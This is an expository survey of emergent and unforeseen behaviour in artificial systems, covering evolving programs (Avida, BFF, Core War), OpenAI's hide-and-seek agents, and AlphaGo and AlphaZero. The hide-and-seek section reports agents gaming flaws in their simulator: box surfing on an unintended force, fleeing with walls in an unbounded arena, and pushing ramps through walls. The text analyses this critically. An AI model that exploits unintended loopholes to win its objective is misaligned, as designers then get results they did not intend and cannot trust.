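The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million each against 12.2 million for those with all nine rewards. Without rewards for simpler functions, nothing preserved the parts needed for EQU. None of the eight simpler functions was essential on its own, though. For each one, at least one of the 23 successful populations reached EQU from a parent that couldn't perform that function.

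In the population the researchers studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th mutated generation in the winning line of descent. A single mutation completed it, but the function depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Just before that, another mutation had disabled one of the simplest functions and more than halved the program's fitness. When the researchers reversed this damaging mutation, EQU disappeared too, which showed that EQU depended on it.

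The researchers foresaw EQU and rewarded it directly, so it was neither unforeseen nor unprogrammed. They didn't specify the route to it, which took between 51 and 721 mutated generations. Redundant code in one evolved program hid some of the instructions it used to perform EQU, so it seemed to need only 17, two fewer than the researchers' best program. The experiment rewarded only nine functions, and the eventual winner in the population they studied could perform all of them, which left no new function to reward.

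### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that start without one.

The experiment used BFF, a language with ten instructions. Four instructions move two read-write heads left or right, two add or subtract 1, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two make loops. The simulation started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Most of these bytes did nothing when executed. The simulation repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran them as one, cut the result in half and returned both halves to the soup. It had no built-in way to copy whole programs and did not reward any behaviour.

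In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds of pairing. One of them used a short loop to copy itself backwards, one byte at a time, into its partner's half. The code was a palindrome, so the reversed copy worked just as well.

A self-copier could have been present in the random code from the start. To check, the researchers stopped 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, and self-copiers had taken over in three of them. When the researchers planted a self-copier at the beginning, self-copiers took over in 22 per cent of runs by the same point. Takeovers were also about as common without random mutations as with them. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

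Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) have since revised this conclusion in *BFF*. The group, which includes two of the original researchers, built a detector that could recognise a self-copier as soon as it appeared. The earlier work could detect self-copiers only once they had spread. The table shows the average number of programs they had to test before finding the first self-copier.

| Source of new programs | Programs tested |
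|---|---|
| Pairs of programs running together | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because the two heads can then more easily start exactly one program length apart, ready to copy. Even when the researchers changed about one byte in 200 at a time, this tuned mixture needed just 1.9 million programs.

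Interaction therefore helps the search much more than mutations that treat all byte values alike, which needed 950 million programs at the same low rate, but less than mutations designed by people who know which bytes are instructions. Self-copiers still need interaction to spread, since programs that never meet can't overwrite each other.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether programs could evolve to do more than copy themselves. They used random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, and gave a program more chances to interact if it correctly evaluated a polynomial such as a quadratic. A correct answer didn't copy the program, so it still had to evolve a way to copy itself.

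The first self-copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying. They displaced programs that had been solving problems, so the number of solved problems fell. Later, a more compact method took over. It used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes and left the rest free for calculation. When the researchers removed that instruction and its closest relatives, the programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time, but the loop took much longer to spread.

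Populations given only one hard polynomial consistently failed to solve it, even with rewards for partial progress. They succeeded when the researchers divided the programs among 32 different problems and let 5 per cent of pairings draw a partner from the whole population. Code that solved an easy problem could then spread to programs working on a harder one and evolve further. The easier problems resemble Avida's simpler functions, which were also chosen by researchers.

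### Core War and Digital Red Queen

The aim in Core War, which dates from 1984, is to interfere with other programs. The programs, called *warriors*, run in a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator places the warriors at random positions and runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior starts with one process, meaning one instruction pointer, and can launch more. A process dies if it tries to execute a DAT instruction. A warrior loses when all its processes are dead, and the last warrior running wins.

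Nothing protects a warrior's code, so any warrior can overwrite any cell. Some "bomb" memory with DAT instructions that an opponent might execute. Others make many copies of themselves, or scan for an opponent before attacking.

Ray doubted that Core War programs could evolve, since almost any random change to a program in an ordinary machine language breaks it. Other researchers later evolved strong warriors for small memories, but most of their methods didn't scale well to the full game. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to propose the mutations. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her to illustrate how species must keep adapting because their rivals do.

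The process starts with one warrior. In each round, it evolves a new warrior to do as well as possible in a battle against all the previous champions at once. The best one becomes the next champion, and the earlier champions never change. Within a round, the search repeats these steps:

1. It picks a warrior at random from an archive.
2. The language model receives the warrior's code and a short manual for Redcode, and rewrites the code in a way that might improve it.
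3. The new warrior fights the earlier champions.
4. The new warrior goes into the archive if it scores higher than the current occupant of its slot, or if the slot is empty.

The archive is a grid in which a warrior's slot depends on how many processes it launches and how much of the memory it uses. Warriors compete only with others in the same slot, so an unusual but mediocre one can survive long enough to lead to a better one. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the grid with a single slot.

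In a battle between $N$ warriors lasting $T$ steps, warrior $i$ scores

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T} \cdot \frac{A_i(\tau)}{\sum_j A_j(\tau)},$$

where $A_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the warrior is still alive at step $\tau$ and 0 if not. In other words, each step has a fixed number of points, which the survivors share equally. If two warriors fight and one dies halfway through, they split the first half's single point and the survivor takes all of the second half's. The final score is 1.5 to 0.5. A warrior therefore does best by staying alive and killing the others early.

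The researchers first tried a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without any evolution, a warrior that the language model wrote beat only 1.7 per cent of them on average. After 1,000 attempts at improvement against each opponent, the evolved warriors together beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human ones, but this set included a specialist trained against each opponent. A single specialist beat or tied with 27.9 per cent on average, which is a better comparison with the 1.7 per cent, although only the 27.9 per cent includes ties.

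They then ran the full procedure 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. Champions from later rounds beat or tied with more of these opponents, which they had not trained against. One of the strongest beat 80 per cent of the human warriors. The best evolved warriors generally used little memory and launched many processes, which made them hard to kill because an opponent had to stop every process.

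Keeping the old champions also reduced circular progress. The researchers counted the sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. When each new warrior had to compete against as many as ten previous champions instead of only the latest, the number of these cycles fell by 77 per cent.

The main finding is that the 96 separate runs drifted towards similar behaviour. Kumar and colleagues represented each champion's behaviour by its list of scores against the human warriors, and these lists became more alike across runs as the rounds went on. But when they compared the programs' code, using numerical representations from another language model, the variation between runs stayed about the same. They liken the result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar features, such as eyes, by different genetic routes.

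The drift is weak. It shows up only in statistics across many runs, and some individual runs don't show it at all. If the fitted trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Similar scores also don't imply similar strategies, since a warrior that bombs and one that copies itself could have similar results against the same opponents. And champions that beat more and more of the same opponents will tend to have similar scores whatever their strategies, because they are all getting closer to a perfect record.

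Even so, one wouldn't expect this of an endless arms race. Within a single run, champions' behaviour also changed less and less from round to round. That is partly due to the design, since each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition and so changes the challenge less.

The warriors' strategies were unprogrammed in the sense that nobody had told the system to bomb or copy. The researchers' clearest surprise was the convergence across runs, which they call "largely unexpected". There is less reason to think that any individual strategy was new. One champion combined bombing with self-copying, but people had used both long before this experiment, and Kumar and colleagues don't show that the combination was new. The language model's training data may also have included material about Core War, although its poor first attempts suggest that it hadn't learned much.

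### What Turing-completeness guarantees

A system is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. Core War's language is Turing-complete, so Kumar and colleagues argue that the game could in principle support an open-ended arms race. Ray similarly argued in 1991 that evolving machine instructions "should be able to generate any level of complexity".

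Actual simulations have limited memory, so they can't produce new programs forever. But a Core War memory with 8,000 cells and $10^{11}$ possible instructions for each has about $10^{88{,}000}$ possible states, and no experiment could examine more than a tiny fraction of them. Running out of possible programs therefore can't explain why novelty slowed in Digital Red Queen or stopped in Tierra.

A better explanation is that most of what a program could do wouldn't help it. A warrior could calculate prime numbers while it fights, for example, but its score depends only on which programs are still running. Turing-completeness makes an enormous range of behaviour possible, but it doesn't affect how much of that behaviour would improve a warrior's score.

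A system that can perform any computation does not necessarily allow programs to copy themselves. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by constructing a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same rule based on their own state and their neighbours'. Simulated computers move along the row and can perform any computation, but a computer halts as soon as it gets close to another or reaches a cell that another has marked. Since no information can pass between the computers, no pattern that does more than sit still can keep copying itself without limit.

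Self-copying programs may never arise, even in a language that allows them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried their random-soup experiment with SUBLEQ, a Turing-complete language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. The shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long, and when they put one in the soup, it often took over quickly. But when they started from random code, none appeared in billions of executions. They also designed a variant in which a self-copier needs only 25 bytes, and still none appeared. The first self-copiers in their other languages were much shorter, so length may be the obstacle, but they have no general theory of which languages will produce self-copiers.

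## Three kinds of action: agents that play hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world, where walls block the view and objects take force to move. The agents can take three kinds of action: moving, grabbing objects and locking them in place. Over several hundred million games, the hiders and seekers went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, two more than the researchers had expected.

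### The rules

Each team has one to three players. The teams share an arena with movable boxes and ramps, and with rooms and walls that nobody can move. The layout changes from game to game.

At each step, a player chooses how hard to push itself in each of two directions and how hard to turn. It also chooses whether to grab the nearest object, which stays attached to the player until it lets go, and whether to lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Players have no jump or climb action, so they need a ramp to get off the ground.

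A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, when the seekers can't move and nobody scores. At every step after that, the hiders gain a point if all of them are out of sight and lose a point if any of them is seen, and the seekers' score is the reverse. Players also lose points for going too far outside the arena.

The players learned by self-play, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to better scores than expected, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. OpenAI had already used the same algorithm and equipment to train a team for the video game Dota 2 and to control a robot hand. All the players shared one policy, but each acted on its own observations and memory. When the researchers gave each player a separate policy, all six stages still appeared but took more games. Benson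 reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that about 4,000 games ran in parallel, and that the players played nearly 500 million in five days.

### The six stages

The players began by moving more or less at random. The seekers then learned to chase the hiders, and the hiders learned to run away.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters during the preparation phase. The seekers couldn't unlock the boxes, so they couldn't get in.

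After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the shelter, run up it and drop in over the top. Only 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

No new kind of strategy appeared for about 270 million games. Then, at somewhere between 380 and 390 million in total, the seekers began *box surfing*:

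1. A seeker pushes a box to the edge of the arena, next to a locked ramp.
2. It runs up the ramp and onto the box.
3. It grabs the box underneath it and pushes itself towards the shelter, taking the box along.
4. From on top of the box, it can see over the shelter's walls or drop inside.

By 458 million games, the hiders had learned to lock all the boxes in advance, which left the seekers with nothing to surf on.

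The scores alone wouldn't have revealed these stages. One team's gain is the other's loss, so an even score may mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. The researchers instead tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the players locked, and watched recordings. These measurements can also mislead, because the distance a ramp moved doesn't show whether the players took it to a shelter or away from one.

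### Why box surfing works

Locking a ramp stops it from moving, but a seeker can still run up it. A ramp at the edge of the arena is too far from the shelter to be useful by itself, but a seeker can use it to get onto a box, which is too tall to climb from the floor.

The next step would fail in real life. A person who stands on a crate and pulls it forwards also pushes backwards on it with their feet. The two forces cancel, so the crate does not move. To move it, the person would have to push against something else, such as the floor or a wall.

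The simulated players don't walk by pushing against the floor. Their move action applies a force directly to the body, as a gust of wind would, and it does so whether or not the player is touching the ground. While a player is holding the box beneath it, that force moves them both. In simplified form, if the player has mass $m$, the box has mass $M$, the player's push is $F$ and the friction between box and floor is $\mu$, the two accelerate together at

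$$a = \frac{F - \mu (m+M) g}{m+M},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. They start to slide as soon as $F$ is greater than the friction, $\mu(m+M)g$. For the person on the crate, the outside force $F$ is zero, so nothing happens however hard they pull.

Box surfing therefore needed no new action, since the seekers already used moving and grabbing to drag boxes along the floor.

### What the researchers expected

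Baker and colleagues wrote that they had expected ramp defence to be the last stage and that the next two surprised them. Their expectation was reasonable, because ramps seemed to be the only tool that could get a seeker into a shelter, and the hiders had put them out of reach.

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that the team had predicted that the players would chase, hide and build forts, and that none of the first four stages surprised them. After ramp defence, they suspected that the experiment had run its course. Bowen Baker, who led the research, said of box surfing, "We were not expecting that to happen, but it was exciting when it did."

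The table grades each stage on this evidence.

| Stage | Team | Games played | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start | Neither |
| Shelters | Hiders | 25 million | Unprogrammed |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million | Unprogrammed |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million | Unprogrammed |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 to 390 million | Unprogrammed and unforeseen |
| Surf defence | Hiders | 458 million | Unprogrammed and unforeseen |

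Running and chasing doesn't count as open-ended behaviour here because the scoring rewards almost exactly that. Nobody programmed the next three stages, but people had supplied the ramps and the locks and could guess how agents would use them. An agent can do little with a ramp except climb it or stop another agent from climbing it.

Surf defence was unforeseen only because box surfing was unforeseen. Once seekers ride boxes, locking the boxes is the obvious response, and the hiders had already learned to lock the ramps. But they took about 70 million games to learn surf defence, compared with 10 million to deal with ramps.

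The evidence for these grades would be stronger if the researchers had written down their expectations before the run instead of describing them after seeing the results. "Not surprised" is also a weaker claim than "predicted", because a strategy can seem unsurprising afterwards even if nobody thought of it beforehand. The two ramp stages may therefore deserve slightly more credit than the table gives them.

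Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, was less impressed than the team. He told Quanta Magazine that programs had already found new strategies in Dota 2 and StarCraft, so he saw little reason for surprise and "no groundbreaking methods".

Shelters and ramps do not meet the strongest grade because they are not new to the record. Box surfing is harder to judge, because there was no earlier play of this game to compare it with.

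### What the stages depended on

Going through these stages required a large *batch size*, the amount of experience that the algorithm uses for each update of the policy. In a comparison of batch sizes, players trained with Baker and colleagues' usual 64,000 took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Larger batches shortened the training time without greatly changing the number of games. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the players didn't reach ramp defence in the games allotted.

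A likely reason is that agents first succeed with a ramp by rare accident. A small batch contains few of these successes, and random variation in everything else can obscure them. A laboratory with less computing power could have run the same game with the same actions and concluded that it supports only two or three strategies.

The agents went through fewer stages when the games were too alike, and the hiders sometimes settled on a cruder strategy of running away with boxes as shields. If the arenas are always similar, a simple trick may work reliably enough that the agents never develop a better one.

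Two small changes could greatly increase the number of games required. One was reducing the minimum number of elongated boxes, and the other was giving each player its own lock in place of the team's shared one. A long box can close a gap that would otherwise take several short ones, so a beginner is more likely to block it by accident. With individual locks, a player can't undo a teammate's mistake, which probably makes building together harder.

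Each of these choices made certain strategies easier for the players to find by chance, without prescribing any of them, much as Avida's rewards for simple functions made it possible for programs to evolve a complex one.

### Curiosity instead of opponents

To find out how much the competition contributed, the researchers compared it with *intrinsic motivation*, which rewards an agent for exploring. In the version they used, an agent with no opponent counts how often it has been in each situation and gets a larger reward for reaching those it has rarely visited.

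The agents' exploration depends on what they count. The researchers first had them count only the positions of boxes, so they could earn a reward only by pushing boxes to new places. The researchers then had them count everything that a hide-and-seek player can observe. In both cases, the agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, and their interactions with the objects became less meaningful as the number of things to count increased. OpenAI concluded that competition would be a better way to produce skills that people recognise as useful, especially in larger and more complicated environments.

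That conclusion is narrow. An agent alone in an arena has no reason to build a shelter, since nobody is looking for it, and the researchers judged by eye which behaviour made sense to a human. The curious agents may well have produced a greater variety of arrangements, but they had no opponent whose behaviour made some arrangements more useful than others.

### Testing the skills elsewhere

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether the goal of work like this is to fit agents to one niche or to reproduce the ability of humans and other animals to deal with unfamiliar situations. Baker and colleagues had run five tests that bear on his question. In each test, they trained hide-and-seek agents further on a new task and compared them with agents that had first learned through curiosity and agents trained from scratch.

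| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear to the left or right and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
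| Blueprint construction | Move boxes onto marked places | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from nothing, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most striking, because the hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games and still had no advantage when the task was to build one around a cylinder.

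OpenAI explains this by saying that the agents' skills were "entangled". A hider learns to move boxes precisely, but it learns this together with everything else about the game, such as where its teammates are and how long it has before the seekers can move. When those circumstances disappear, its ability to build doesn't fully transfer. The hiders therefore had a policy that produced shelters in one setting, rather than a general idea of a shelter that they applied to the game. The behaviour is impressive, but it is little evidence of what else they could do.

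### Invention or bug?

Box surfing, the most famous result of the experiment, exploits a flaw in the simulation that let players push themselves along with nothing to push against. The designers hadn't meant this to be useful. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such stories, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat box surfing as a bug in the simulator and say that the designers wanted the kinds of strategy a human player might try. OpenAI's researchers counted it as one of their six strategies, but also gave it as an example of agents exploiting the physics in an unintended way.

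The players also exploited early versions of the arena, which had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so that they always won. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into the outer wall at an angle that sent them through it and out of the game.

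One reason to dismiss box surfing is that we learn more from it about the simulator than about the seekers. If the designers had let players push themselves only while touching the ground, box surfing would have been impossible, and the progression might have stopped at ramp defence, as they expected. A robot that had learned to box surf also couldn't do it in the real world.

But a player can learn only from what happens when it acts, so it can't know which rules the designers intended. In the seekers' world, pushing off from the top of a box works as reliably as pushing off from the floor. The flaw also made only one step of the strategy possible. A seeker still had to take a box to a distant ramp first, away from the hiders it was trying to find. People would probably call box surfing clever if the force had been a deliberate feature of the game.

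So box surfing was an invention within the rules as the computer applied them. But it is questionable evidence that competition produces unforeseen strategies. Designers usually fix the flaws they foresee, so the flaws that remain are mostly ones nobody thought of, and a strategy that exploits one will almost always be unforeseen. Counting such strategies partly measures how carefully people wrote the simulator.

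The same project produced a less famous result in a variant where the hiders guarded food. They walled the seekers into a corner instead of building the fort that the researchers expected. This did not require a flaw in the physics, since a person with heavy enough boxes could do the same. It is therefore better evidence that players with only these three kinds of action can find something their designers overlooked.

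Flaws also differ in whether they let the contest continue. Running away forever ended it, because the seekers had no possible reply and nothing further to learn. Box surfing, however, led to a sixth stage. If the goal is to keep new strategies coming, whether opponents can respond to a strategy may matter more than whether the designers intended the rule that made it possible.

### Does it end at six?

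Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play with simple rules, in a sufficiently complex environment, could lead to "open-ended growth" in complexity. But they concede that their own environment will probably not produce more than the six stages they saw.

The two claims are compatible, because the first is about environments that nobody had yet built. But the six stages are weak evidence for the first claim. They show that an autocurriculum can continue for several rounds, but not whether a richer world would keep it going indefinitely or only for longer. Danny Lange of Unity Technologies, which makes video game software, told Quanta Magazine that nothing prevented the players' use of tools from becoming more and more complex. The researchers disagreed about this version of the game.

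Their view is probably right, although the run was too short to establish it. Training continued for only about 40 million games after surf defence appeared, whereas about 270 million games had passed without a new stage before box surfing. Anyone who had stopped at 200 million games would have wrongly reported a plateau with four stages.

The rules give a better reason to expect an end to new strategies. By the sixth stage, the hiders have locked every ramp and box, and the seekers can't unlock them. The hiders always move first, so they can do this before the seekers have a turn. If they finish in time, the seekers can move nothing except themselves, and the hiders have no reason to change a strategy that works.

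A similar argument made ramp defence look final, but it failed because of a rule nobody had thought about. A second overlooked rule could restart the progression. Even so, the players can't add objects or actions to their world, so the number of possible surprises is fixed and fairly small.

### Later versions

Researchers have since borrowed the idea more often than they have repeated the experiment. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) built a flat world in which players fight to stay inside a shrinking safe zone. At each step, a player has three choices for each of three movements and three yes-or-no choices: attack, use an item or give it away. This makes $3^3 \times 2^3 = 216$ combinations. The world has realistic physics and, in some versions, boxes that players can place as obstacles. Fanti reports only "some simple emergent strategies".

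A small action space and a few rivals evidently don't guarantee a long progression, but it is hard to tell what was missing. The work was a master's thesis, so it probably didn't have OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI's own players stalled when their batches were too small. The flat world also has no equivalent of a ramp, so one side has fewer ways to counter the other's obstacles.

*A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) uses hide-and-seek for a more practical purpose, simulating tasks like search and rescue. Up to 20 searchers look for hidden people, who may stay still. Hiders that never adapt can't create new problems for the searchers, so an autocurriculum requires both sides to learn.

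*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) studies shared tools in a world where agents gather materials and make things. Agents in a group were more likely than a lone agent to reach the harder achievements, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal. The researchers attributed this to agents using crafting tables that others had built, which let them skip steps. But the designers had listed the achievements in advance, so reaching more of them isn't evidence of unforeseen strategy.

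*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work closest to the original game. It replaces the untrained players with a pretrained AI model whose training had already covered objects and tools. One hider prepares the arena and then hands over to one seeker. Each sees only computer-generated images from its own point of view, and acts by writing short Python programs that move it and handle objects. After every round of five games, each side reviews what it did and adds notes, sometimes with code, to a "playbook" that it consults in later rounds.

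The hiders were building shelters by the fourth round (within 20 games), and the seekers were using ramps by the tenth (within 50). OpenAI's players had needed about 25 million and 100 million games to reach the same two stages. One seeker's first leap from a ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

Chi and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare efficiency directly, because OpenAI's 2019 players started with no knowledge. Chi and colleagues' agents already had ideas and had to work out how to carry them out. They could also save useful routines and reuse them, while OpenAI's players chose every push and grab afresh.

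For the same reason, the new experiment provides little evidence about invention. Text from the web explains what ramps are for, and a model trained on it may well have been trained on coverage of OpenAI's widely reported experiment. Even box surfing, which OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected in 2019, would no longer count as unforeseen if such a model produced it.

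## One move per turn: programs that play Go and chess

On each turn in Go, a player places one stone on an empty point of the board or passes. Chess players also make one move at a time, from a short list of legal ones. The rules of both games are public and apply equally to people and programs, so a surprising win is less likely to come from a flaw in the software. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, such a flaw let seekers surf on boxes. People have also recorded their Go and chess games for centuries, so researchers can compare a program's play with that record, which they couldn't do for hide-and-seek.

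The comparison has to be about kinds of move, though, because exact sequences soon become unique. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found that 99 per cent of opening sequences in professional Go had departed from every earlier game by move 21. A program that plays a new sequence has therefore done only what professionals do in almost every game. The move also has to be good, since anyone can make a bad move that no expert has tried.

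### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing different versions of itself.

In the second game, AlphaGo played Black. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, according to You On AI's *Move 37*. Players usually prefer the third or fourth line at this stage, because a stone on the fifth leaves the opponent room to take territory between it and the edge. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play this one. In a statement reproduced by History of Information, DeepMind put the chance at 1 in 10,000.

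The move baffled the commentators and, at first, Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and had since advised DeepMind's team. After about ten seconds, he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that the move went against all conventional teaching and that "no experienced human player would ever have played it". AlphaGo won the game, and the match four games to one.

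The estimate of 1 in 10,000 shows that move 37 was very unusual, but somebody could still have played one like it before. DeepMind gave the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee played and which led to AlphaGo's only defeat. Shin and colleagues' records contain more than 5.8 million professional moves. If each of those positions had offered one move with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, players would have chosen such a move about 580 times.

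The experts' reactions are better evidence because they concern the kind of move. Fan Hui's initial confusion also suggests that the team hadn't foreseen the move. A search of old games for similar moves in similar positions would be even more convincing.

### How professionals changed their play

Human players would have had little to learn from move 37 if it had been a one-off. Shin and colleagues examined whether professional play changed after AlphaGo, using the first 60 moves of games from 1950 to 2021.

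They judged the quality of each move with KataGo, a later program much stronger than any human. KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The player's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's 52 per cent, the player scored 97.

Researchers measured the novelty of each game by finding the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game. Novelty by this measure should fall over time, because each new game adds to the record and makes it harder for later games to produce a new sequence early.

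The quality of Go players' moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from earlier games sooner. Before these programs appeared, the first move that differed from earlier recorded games scored about 0.61 points lower on average than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to only 0.09 points.

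Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Several results count against this as the whole explanation:

- About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, when players are almost always in positions that nobody has seen before.
- Players also did better immediately after an opponent had left the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
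- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copying them would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. The study compares one period with another and has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves themselves made people play better. Their quality score also depends on KataGo's evaluations, and players who train with such programs may come to adopt those evaluations, including any mistaken ones.

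### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, but much of what it learned was already known to human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the relative values it gave the pieces, which had not been programmed in, ended up close to those in chess books.

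AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, White overwhelmingly began by moving the king's pawn two squares. The variety of first moves in that period was equivalent to an even choice between about 1.3 moves, rising to 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 legal first moves roughly equal chances and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven. The difference may be partly due to the data, since the human games come from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include those it played as a beginner.

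To find ideas that people didn't already have, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside AlphaZero's neural network. The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, $z$, before choosing a move. The researchers assumed that an idea, or *concept*, corresponds to another list of numbers, $v$, and that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. They then searched for new concepts in four steps:

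1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Anything that explained the disagreement was probably an advanced idea.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for the simplest $v$ that was at least as present throughout the preferred line:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

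Here, $z_t^{+}$ describes the position $t$ moves into the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the position at the same point in a worse one. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the total size of the entries in $v$, pushes most of them to zero. For concepts that consist of avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned the concept could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Finally, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's representations of AlphaZero's games than from its representations of human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

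The last step is an indirect comparison with the human record, which can show that an idea is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of people's, but not that no one ever had it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

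| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of White's king. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to attack a knight, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the apparently wasted move later allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. If Black's pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

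Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero was novel in how it combined such ideas and in the positions where it used them. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves on the first four puzzles, then found two on the four new puzzles for this concept.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently didn't learn, which involved valuing space above winning back a pawn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught the concept, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle afterwards. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

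The experiment is small, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have just encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked for this kind of general improvement by also training it on random positions, from which it learned less. They had no equivalent comparison for the grandmasters. The results are evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but they don't establish how many of these ideas are new.

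### How a weak player beat KataGo

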